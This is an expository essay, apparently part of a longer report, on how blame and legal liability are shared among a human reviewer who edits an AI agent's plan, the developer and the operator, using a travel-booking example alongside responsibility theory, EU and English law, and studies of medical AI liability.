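For the edited flight, the situations differ in what the software does next. If it moves the taxi and lunch, the edit does no harm and scores 0. If it leaves them alone, the edit scores 1. The reviewer's degree of blame is therefore the probability that the other steps would stay as they were. With some illustrative probabilities:

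| What the reviewer had to go on | Probability that the other steps stay put | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| The software moved dependent steps after nearly all earlier edits | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| This was the reviewer's first edit, and the screen gave no explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The screen showed the 10:30 taxi and said that it would not move | 1 | 1 |

If blame depended only on what reviewers believed, a careless reviewer could escape it by never reading the screen. Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be judged by what the person should have known. In their example, a doctor doesn't know about a drug's side effects, and a patient with high blood pressure dies from them. Judged by the doctor's own beliefs, the degree of blame is 0. But if the medical literature documents the danger well, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure.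 By that standard, the doctor's degree of blame is high.

The degree of blame also depends on when the reviewer's knowledge is assessed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame (2014)* says that people assessing their own blame in hindsight should use their probabilities after the event. By then, the reviewer knows that the taxi didn't move, so the degree of blame rises to 1 whatever the screen showed. This is a reasonable way to decide what to change next time, but an unfair way to judge the reviewer's care. To judge that, an investigator should reconstruct the screen as it was at the moment of the edit.

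The formula also shows how a developer's position differs from a reviewer's. Suppose the developer knows that, without a recheck, one edited trip in 20 will lead to a missed appointment. For any particular trip, the developer's degree of blame for omitting the recheck is only 0.05. But if the failures are independent, the probability of at least one missed appointment in 100 edited trips is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

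and a recheck would have prevented all of them. The developer can't know whose lunch will fail, but can be almost certain that somebody's will. The reviewer of a single trip has no such certainty.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their definitions, though both matter to moral judgement. If the airline had already cancelled the 10:00 flight, the 13:00 one might have been the best option. The reviewer would then deserve less criticism for choosing it, but might still have had a duty to tell the client.

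### A person's average share of the decisions

The scores above concern one missed lunch. A developer designing a review screen needs to know how much reviewers will influence decisions in general. Douer and Meyer argue that 1/(k + 1) is of little use for this, because it applies to a known set of past actions and leaves out chance. It also fits poorly when a person and a machine do interdependent parts of a job.

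Their own measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. In general,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. For a system in which a machine makes a recommendation Y and a person then determines the outcome Z, the person's share is

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

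The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the machine's recommendation is known. If the person always follows the recommendation, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the outcome is independent of the recommendation, the share is 1.

Suppose that an agent recommends a morning flight for half of all trips and an afternoon flight for the other half, and that the reviewer switches to the other flight 10% of the time. Both flights are still equally common among the bookings, so H(Z) = 1. Once we know the recommendation, the booking matches it with a probability of 0.9, so

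H(Z | Y) = −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

The reviewer's share is 47%. Other rates of switching give these results:

| How often the reviewer switches the flight | Reviewer's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of trips | 8% |
| 10% of trips | 47% |
| 50% of trips | 100% |
| Always | 0% |

The last two rows show the limits of the measure. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin gets full responsibility, while one who reverses every recommendation gets none, because the recommendation still predicts the booking perfectly. The measure captures how unpredictable the person makes the outcome, which is a good guide to their contribution only if they act sensibly.

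This measure can still show where control is missing. If the same reviewer never changes the taxi, the agent's proposal fully determines the taxi time, and the reviewer's share of that time is 0%. A single figure for the whole trip would hide that the reviewer often chooses the flight but never the taxi.

Douer and Meyer calculated the share for a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not. A human operator always had the final say. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%. The calculation assumed that operators act rationally, so they follow a machine that is usually right.

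The operator's share was higher when the operator and the machine had very different priorities, for example about the harm of attacking the wrong object. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the share rose from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%. This is encouraging for editing, because reviewers often edit a plan when they care about something the agent has given too little weight.

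Real people don't always rely on machines as much as they should. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students act as quality inspectors. The students saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject the ones that probably came from a taller, "defective" group. A red or green light showed how a computer had classified each rectangle. For half the students, the heights of the two groups overlapped so much that the groups were hard to tell apart. Every student worked with two computer systems, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87% of the time.

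| Student's own ability | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close except when students had a hard task and a good system. These students kept relying on their own eyes when they should have left nearly everything to the computer. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. A large human share therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, and an operator shouldn't try to raise that share for its own sake. It makes sense to give reviewers more influence over decisions where they know more than the agent.

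### What a reviewer can be expected to catch

A standard based on what the reviewer should have known has to account for what reviewers actually notice. Studies of people who correct machine output give some guidance, although few concern plans.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. A computer produced each initial forecast of demand, and planners could then change it. On average, the changes improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. Planners also wrongly raised forecasts more often than they wrongly lowered them, which suggests that they were too optimistic.

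One likely explanation is that planners made large changes when they had information the computer lacked, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when a number just looked wrong to them. If so, reviewers are most reliable when they base an edit on specific information. A reviewer who has just spoken to the client is a good judge of the lunch time, but one who moves a taxi by five minutes because 10:30 "seems tight" may be no better than the agent.

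A demand planner changes one number and can later compare it with actual sales, but a reviewer's edit also affects other steps, so even a well-informed edit can spoil the plan. The forecasting study supports holding reviewers accountable for the content of their edits, but it provides no evidence that they can foresee these wider effects.

People also like to edit for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy and could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could overrule ten of its 20 forecasts, 73% chose it, and when they could adjust every forecast by up to ten percentiles,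 76% did. The groups that could make changes also predicted more accurately, mainly because more of their members used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the permitted change:

| Permitted change to each forecast | Chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
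| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

The amount of control people had hardly affected whether they would use a better method. Dietvorst and colleagues present this as good news, since a small concession is enough to win people over. It is also a warning about responsibility, because an operator could gain reviewers' acceptance with an edit button that lets them change very little, then cite the button as proof that the reviewers were in control.

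In the first experiment, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own ended up 8.2 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see it. This pull towards the model improved accuracy because the model was good. But a reviewer who starts from the agent's plan may be drawn towards its mistakes in the same way.

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review can therefore remove most of the serious errors, at least when the reviewer knows the note's contents. But in simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

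The errors that remain may be omissions. *For the record* says these may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. In the edited trip, the 13:00 flight and the 10:30 taxi both look normal, but the link between them is missing. A reviewer could carefully proofread every line and still approve the plan.

Frequent editing doesn't prove thorough checking either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In trials at real clinics, clinicians had to change nearly all drafts before sending them. This suggests the clinicians read what they sent, but a count of edits leaves out the errors nobody corrected. A reviewer who fixes the client's name in the email may look diligent in the log and still have overlooked the lunch.

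### When nobody seems to be in control

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what they can control and foresee. If a machine learns to behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users can predict, it may cause harm for which nobody is responsible by that standard.

The missed lunch is a weak example of such a gap. The reviewer didn't foresee that the taxi booking would stay the same, and the developer knew nothing about this trip. But the developer could easily foresee that people would replace flights and that later steps would sometimes depend on those flights. A gap would be more plausible if the agent had rechecked the plan with software that nearly always worked, but the check had failed in a way that no test had revealed.

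A different worry is that people will find someone to blame too easily. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Douer and Meyer note that designers often keep a human in the loop to handle unexpected events, even when that person may be unable to. A reviewer who makes an edit is especially exposed, because the log shows their name next to the 13:00 flight but has no entry for the missing recheck.

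Research on shared control gives some reason for this worry. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. In the trip, the reviewer overlooked the taxi and the software failed to recheck it, so observers might also blame the software too little. But the study's cases were hypothetical and involved a death, so the effect may differ for a missed lunch.

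Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which would help to prevent both gaps and misplaced blame. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, summarise them as follows:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant people's reasons, so that it would act differently if their reasons were different.
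- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

The edited trip passes part of the tracking test. The agent booked the 13:00 flight because the reviewer wanted it, and would have booked another if the reviewer had typed another. But the purpose of the trip was to meet the client, and the agent didn't adjust the taxi booking to serve that purpose. In later work, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish immediate reasons from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every pedestrian and still fail to reflect its passenger's preference for arriving safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an agent that changes only the flight responds to the reviewer's immediate reason but not to the purpose of the trip.

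An agent that moves the taxi and lunch by itself does better on tracking, but it can do worse on tracing. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, argue that if a system adapts on its own, the people in charge will probably lose their moral understanding of what it does. They want people to make the final decision about changes to the system and a log to record the reasoning. They are discussing changes to a system's behavior, but the same approach suits repairs to a plan, because the agent can show the repairs to the reviewer before it contacts the client.

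### Answering for harm without being at fault

Baum and colleagues try to close the responsibility gap by separating blame from answerability, which means owing the affected people an explanation. They argue that the principal, the person who sets an agent's goals and limits, is answerable for harms their role requires them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong.

Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It might forward an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or turn down so many meetings that a student gets no supervision. The student can demand an explanation even if the leader had no way of noticing each refusal. The leader can then respond in several ways:

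- justify what happened, by showing that the refusals were right;
- excuse it, by admitting that the rules were inadequate but explaining why the mistake was understandable;
- argue that preventing this harm was not part of the role;
- deny that the agent caused it;
- acknowledge the harm or apologise.

Blame becomes appropriate only if the leader can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that they had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Following earlier work by Maximilian Kiener, Baum and colleagues reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The leader may have had no chance to stop a particular email, but had an earlier chance to take precautions against misdirected emails in general.

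This reply works better for some people than for others. An operator that sets up a travel agent can test it, restrict it and decide what reviewers will see, but an employee who is sent a single flight booking to approve can do none of this. If people are answerable because of precautions they could have taken earlier, the operator should answer for the missed lunch even when the reviewer has a complete excuse. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single principal and leave shared oversight for later work.

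Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that responsibility is a pie, in which a larger slice for one person leaves less for the others. If a principal sets reasonable rules but the technology fails to follow them, the principal and the technology's provider must each answer in full. This agrees with the scores of 1 for both the edit and the missing recheck. The client still has to decide whom to ask first. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who has to pay.

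Answerability can become too easy if everyone owes an explanation, because each party can offer a polite one and change nothing. So an explanation of the missed lunch should include what the party giving it could have done differently. The developer, for example, could perhaps have added the recheck.

### Testing a simple rule

These ideas suggest a rule that is easy to remember. The reviewer answers for the content of the edit and for whatever the screen showed, while the developer and operator answer for consequences that the reviewer couldn't see. Some variations on the trip show where it works:

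| Case | Who answers under the rule | Is this fair? |
|---|---|---|
| The screen showed only the flight | Reviewer for the flight, developer and operator for the missed lunch | Yes |
| A warning said that the traveller would miss lunch, and the reviewer continued | Reviewer for both | Yes, if the reviewer could have fixed the problem |
| The taxi was on line 37 of a 60-line plan | Reviewer for both | Doubtful, since few people would notice it |
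| The screen left out the lunch, but the reviewer had arranged it personally | Developer and operator for the missed lunch | No, since the reviewer knew about it |
| The 13:00 flight was diverted because of a sudden storm | Developer and operator for the delay | Only if they owe an explanation rather than deserve blame |
| The agent had proposed a hotel in the wrong city, and the reviewer left it in | Reviewer for the hotel | Only in part |

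The 60-line plan shows the rule's greatest weakness. If the reviewer is responsible for anything on the screen, a developer can escape responsibility by displaying everything. The reviewer would then be a moral crumple zone, blamed for problems that were buried in a long document. For a consequence to count as shown, the software should state it near the edit, in words such as "The taxi leaves before this flight lands". The reviewer also needs enough time to read the warning and some way to act on it.

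The lunch that the reviewer arranged shows that the screen can't be the only test. A reviewer should also answer for what they already knew and for what someone in their job should know. A professional travel booker should realise that a later flight may affect a taxi, while a manager who approves one trip a year may assume that the software will handle it. Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction between what their doctor knew and what the doctor should have known.

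In the storm case, the rule has to be about answerability. The developer and operator can clear themselves of blame by explaining that nobody could have predicted the diversion. That would be harder if the agent had learned of the diversion at noon and failed to tell the client.

The wrong hotel shows why one party's responsibility shouldn't cancel another's. The agent made the mistake, and the reviewer had a chance to catch it. The developer should have to explain the bad proposal, and the reviewer why they let it through. Otherwise, adding a human reviewer would relieve the developer of responsibility for every error the reviewer could see, however often the agent made it.

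The rule also has to distinguish the developer's responsibility from the operator's. The developer should be responsible for a missing recheck if it never built one, and the operator should be responsible if it switched the recheck off to save time. If the operator knowingly bought software without a recheck and then gave its reviewers no time to do the checking themselves, both should be responsible.

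With these changes, the reviewer is responsible for the edit, for what they knew or should have known, and for consequences that the software made clear in time. The developer and operator are responsible for consequences they left hidden and for the agent's own mistakes, even if a reviewer missed those mistakes too.

The phrase "made clear" needs evidence, which a developer can collect before releasing the software. The developer could give 100 typical reviewers a plan with a planted fault, such as the 10:30 taxi, ask them to change the flight, and count how many notice the fault. The operator could repeat the test with its own staff at the end of a working day, when they are tired. If 85 of the 100 reviewers miss the taxi, the next one to miss it was probably no more careless than the others, and the developer needs to change the screen.

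## What the law says about who answers for an edited action

A missed lunch is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, so this section uses a version of the trip in which the client is injured. The client has a severe peanut allergy. The agent proposes a restaurant and a message warning its kitchen about the allergy. The reviewer, an assistant at the traveller's company, swaps the restaurant for one closer to the hotel. The software books the new restaurant but still sends the warning to the old one. The client eats a sauce made with peanuts and spends three days in hospital.

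The client could claim against the assistant, the company that operates the agent, or the developer that built it, but not against the agent. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an AI system can't be liable in English law because it has no legal personality. Unlike a company, it can't own property, sign contracts or appear in court, and it has no money to pay the hospital bill.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

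The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers the Act's definition of an AI system broad enough to cover them. Most of the duties that concern reviewers apply only to high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. The Act calls the developer of a system the provider and the operator the deployer.

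The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what a high-risk system must enable its human overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
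- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Replacing one applicant on an agent's shortlist would normally count as overriding its output. But Article 14 has no rule for the steps that depend on the change, such as an interview invitation already addressed to the removed applicant. The duty to help overseers interpret the output offers some support for rechecking those steps, because a reviewer can hardly interpret a shortlist correctly without seeing the invitations that go with it.

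The same article has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not cover corrections, so if the first reviewer changes the match to a different person, it is unclear whether the second has to confirm the new match.

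Operators also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A company that gave reviewers an edit button but only ten seconds per decision would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

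None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains both articles.

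Even then, they probably won't apply to the trip. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists the areas in Annex III, which include employment, education, policing and migration but not travel booking. Someone who uses an agent to plan a holiday also isn't a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use, as VDE notes.

In one case, the AI Act attaches a legal consequence to human review. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* explains that publishers must disclose AI-generated content on matters of public interest unless it has had human review or editorial control. The rule is about informing readers, so it doesn't settle who is liable if the content is wrong.

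### Editing an output and modifying a system

An operator can take over the provider's duties by changing the system itself. The European Commission's *Article 25* transfers those duties if the operator puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is essentially a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

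A change to one output leaves the system as it was. Other changes are harder to classify:

| Change | What it alters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer replaces one applicant on a shortlist | One output | The provider stays the same |
| A reviewer ticks "do this in future" | A setting the provider planned for | The provider probably stays the same |
| The operator retrains the agent on a year of edits | The system | The operator may become the provider, if the original assessment didn't cover retraining |
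| A company uses its travel agent to decide whom to promote | The purpose | The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system |

The third row is the least certain. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification as a particular problem for agents, whose behaviour can drift during use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

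When an operator becomes the provider, the original provider no longer holds that role for that system but must help the operator. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes information about known limitations and failures. A developer that knew its software left later steps unchanged after an edit would therefore have to tell the operator. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

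### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act sets safety duties, but the client in hospital needs compensation. The law firm Ashurst notes that the EU has scrapped a proposed directive on AI liability. The client's main options are therefore national law and the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

This directive counts software as a product and, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, treats a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

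The only damage that counts is death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. The client's hospital stay and any earnings lost because of it qualify, but a missed meeting or a wasted $250 fare does not.

The client has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its design, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. A developer that supplies an edit button would struggle to argue that editing was unforeseeable. The client could argue that software is unsafe if it separates an allergy warning from its meal. The developer could reply that a booking tool isn't a safety device, and that the instructions told reviewers to check every step. The directive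 has no rule on edits that settles this.

It does make the proof easier. If the client presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as a record of what the assistant saw. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the client shows it is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

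Article 13 is the provision most directly relevant to the edit. Under it, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't fall because an act or omission by a third party, here the assistant, also contributed to the damage. If the software was defective and the client lost €20,000, the client can recover all of it from the developer, even if the assistant was careless.

The result can change if the injured person was at fault. Suppose the client never told the waiter about the allergy, and the court considers this a quarter of the fault. The court may then reduce the developer's liability to €15,000. The same article covers the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible. So if the client's own secretary had chosen the restaurant, the developer could try to have the award reduced.

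After paying, the developer may be able to recover part of the money from the company or the assistant under national law. But it can't use a contract to limit what it owes the client. A licence clause stating that "the reviewer is responsible for all edited actions" could affect how the developer and the company divide the cost, but it wouldn't reduce the client's claim.

The European Union's directive doesn't make the assistant or the company liable, unless the company also acts as a manufacturer. The company would do so if it had built the agent for its own use, or if it had substantially modified the software outside the developer's control and then put the new version into service. In the second case, it could still escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed. Swapping a restaurant changes the plan, not the product, so it doesn't make the assistant a manufacturer.

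### Negligence in common-law countries

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, the client could also sue for negligence. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It covers harm that AI causes unintentionally and concludes that existing English law is generally flexible enough for disputes about AI. The statement isn't binding, as Stevens & Bolton point out. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce expects ordinary contract and tort law to govern most cases. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that few cases about liability for AI have reached the courts.

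A claim in negligence needs a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. Each possible defendant could have breached a different duty:

- **The assistant** may have been careless if the allergy message was on the screen. If the screen showed only the restaurant, and the assistant had no other way of knowing about the allergy, there was probably no breach.
- **The company** may have been careless if it gave the assistant no training, allowed too little time, or switched off a check of edited plans.
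- **The developer** may have been careless if it could have foreseen that changing a restaurant would strand the messages connected with it.

The developer might argue that the assistant's edit broke the chain of causation. English courts are reluctant to accept this argument when the later act is exactly what the defendant should have guarded against. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while their guards slept and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, although the offenders had acted of their own free will. A developer that invites people to edit plans has at least as much reason to expect edits as the Home Office had to expect an escape.

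The missed lunch is different because the company lost money but nobody was hurt. English negligence law generally gives no compensation for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for preventing it. A company that loses a deal would therefore have to rely mainly on its contract with the developer. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says that contracts will often allocate such risks, and that cases are harder without one.

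### How a human edit can make the operator liable

Under vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This requires a wrong by a person, so it doesn't apply to the agent's own choices. If the agent had mixed up the restaurants without human involvement, the client would have to prove fault by the company or the developer, or rely on product liability.

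A careless edit by the assistant gives the client another way to claim against the company, which is vicariously liable for the assistant however carefully it chose the software and trained its staff. Adding a human reviewer can therefore make it easier to win a case against the operator. The reviewer may still prevent many more accidents than they cause, so this is no reason to remove them, but an operator shouldn't assume that human review will protect it in court.

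In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal, as an assistant does when booking hotels for a company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Under this view, booking a hotel through an AI agent is legally much like booking it through a website.

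Air Canada put forward the opposite view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case. Its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. No one had edited the chatbot's answer, so the case doesn't show how the tribunal would have treated a human edit.

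A principal has to honour contracts that its agent makes with actual or apparent authority. When an assistant with a $300 limit books a $500 suite, the hotel can still hold the company to the booking if the company led the hotel to believe that the assistant had the authority to make it.

If the assistant had neither kind of authority, the company can still adopt the booking afterwards, which is called ratification. Ratification has two conditions that matter for edits. The company has to know the important facts, and it has to accept or refuse the transaction as a whole, so it can't keep the suite and pay only $300.

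An edit is an instruction to do something different, and its legal effect depends on what the reviewer had authority to change. It is not a ratification, because it comes before the action. Ratification becomes relevant when the software does something the reviewer didn't authorise. If the software moves the taxi to 13:30 without asking, and the company learns of this and tells the traveller to take it, the company has in effect accepted the change. But since software isn't a legal agent, a court might call this acceptance of a contract instead of ratification.

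On either view, silence from someone who doesn't know the facts is weak evidence of consent. The assistant who approved the new restaurant did not also approve sending a warning to the wrong kitchen.

### When doctors depart from a machine's advice

Doctors already use software that recommends treatments, and courts judge their decisions by a standard of care. In the United States, this is traditionally the skill and knowledge that doctors normally have, though some states ask what a reasonable doctor would do. In England, under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment. Under any of these standards, a doctor can be negligent even when following the software's advice, and rejecting or altering that advice is not negligent in itself.

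AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that some legal scholars concluded doctors should be wary of unusual advice from medical AI. They argue that the safest way to use it is to confirm what a doctor already intends to do, because liability law protects standard care. This could discourage doctors from using AI where it would improve on standard care.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI system's advice. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about a drug. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment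 harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating meant a lower risk of liability.

Of the 2,060 people who completed the study, 1,356 remained after exclusions, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, whom they surveyed in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The average ratings were:

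| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat study | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard | Accepts | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Rejects | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

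In the first study, a doctor scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave than if it hadn't, whether that dose was standard or non-standard. Giving the standard dose instead of the non-standard one added 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed. So the AI's agreement mattered almost twice as much as following standard care.

Both effects were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points, when Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in the United States. All three groups still judged it more reasonable for the doctor to accept standard advice than to reject it. Whether the doctor accepted or rejected non-standard advice made little difference to their judgments.

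Neither experiment included a doctor who altered the advice. Suppose the AI recommends 4,500 mg and the doctor gives 2,700 mg, halfway to the standard dose. This dose matches neither the AI's recommendation nor standard practice, so jurors might rate it as harshly as the combination in the last row, or they might see it as a sensible compromise by a cautious doctor. Adding a fifth scenario would be an easy way to find out. Until someone tests it, a doctor who edits a recommendation should record a medical reason for the exact dose, because the AI's having recommended something similar may not count for much.

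The results are also a limited guide to real trials, because participants heard no competing experts, did not deliberate with other jurors, and rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict. But a mock-trial study described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* also found that jurors' views of a doctor's liability depend on how the doctor used the AI. So it could matter whether an agent's reviewer changed a plan after checking it or simply overruled it.

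### Newer rules for agents

In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for organisations that use AI agents. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance on using agents responsibly. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, one of the framework's four parts aims to keep people accountable by defining important checkpoints that require human approval. Booking a restaurant for someone with a severe allergy could be such a checkpoint. But requiring approval doesn't settle whether a reviewer who changes the restaurant has also approved the message that goes with the booking.

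California's AB 316 limits the defences available in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, starting on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer in the allergy case therefore couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could argue that the assistant who changed the restaurant was at fault.

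This makes an edit more useful to the developer in California than under the EU directive. Suppose the client's losses are $12,000 in hospital bills and $8,000 for pain, and a jury finds the developer 60% at fault for negligence and the company 40%. California generally lets the client collect all the financial losses from either defendant, but limits each defendant's liability for pain to its own share. The developer would owe the client at most $12,000 + 0.6 × $8,000 = $16,800. For a defective product in the EU, it could owe the full $20,000 if national law compensates for pain.

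AB 316, the EU directive and Articles 14, 25 and 26 of the AI Act contain no specific rule for a human edit to an agent's proposal. A court would have to apply the general rules to the facts, and small changes to the allergy case could lead to different results:

| What happened | EU product liability | Negligence in England |
|---|---|---|
| The screen showed only the restaurant | The developer is liable if the software was defective | The developer may be liable, and the assistant probably isn't |
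| The screen warned that the allergy message would go to the old restaurant, but the assistant continued | A defect is harder to prove, but the assistant's carelessness wouldn't reduce the developer's liability for one | The assistant is probably liable, and so is the company as employer |
| The company switched off a check that would have caught the error | The developer may argue that the software was safe as supplied | The company may be liable for its own decision |
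| The company had built the agent for its own use | The company is liable as the manufacturer if the software was defective | The company may be liable as both developer and operator |
| The client ate elsewhere and only lost a business deal | The directive doesn't cover the loss | The client probably can't recover the loss |

The first two rows differ only in what the screen showed, so the client may need a record of it. Under the EU directive, the client generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but that duty won't cover most travel agents. If the company deletes its log after six months, the assistant may also lose the best evidence that the allergy warning never appeared.
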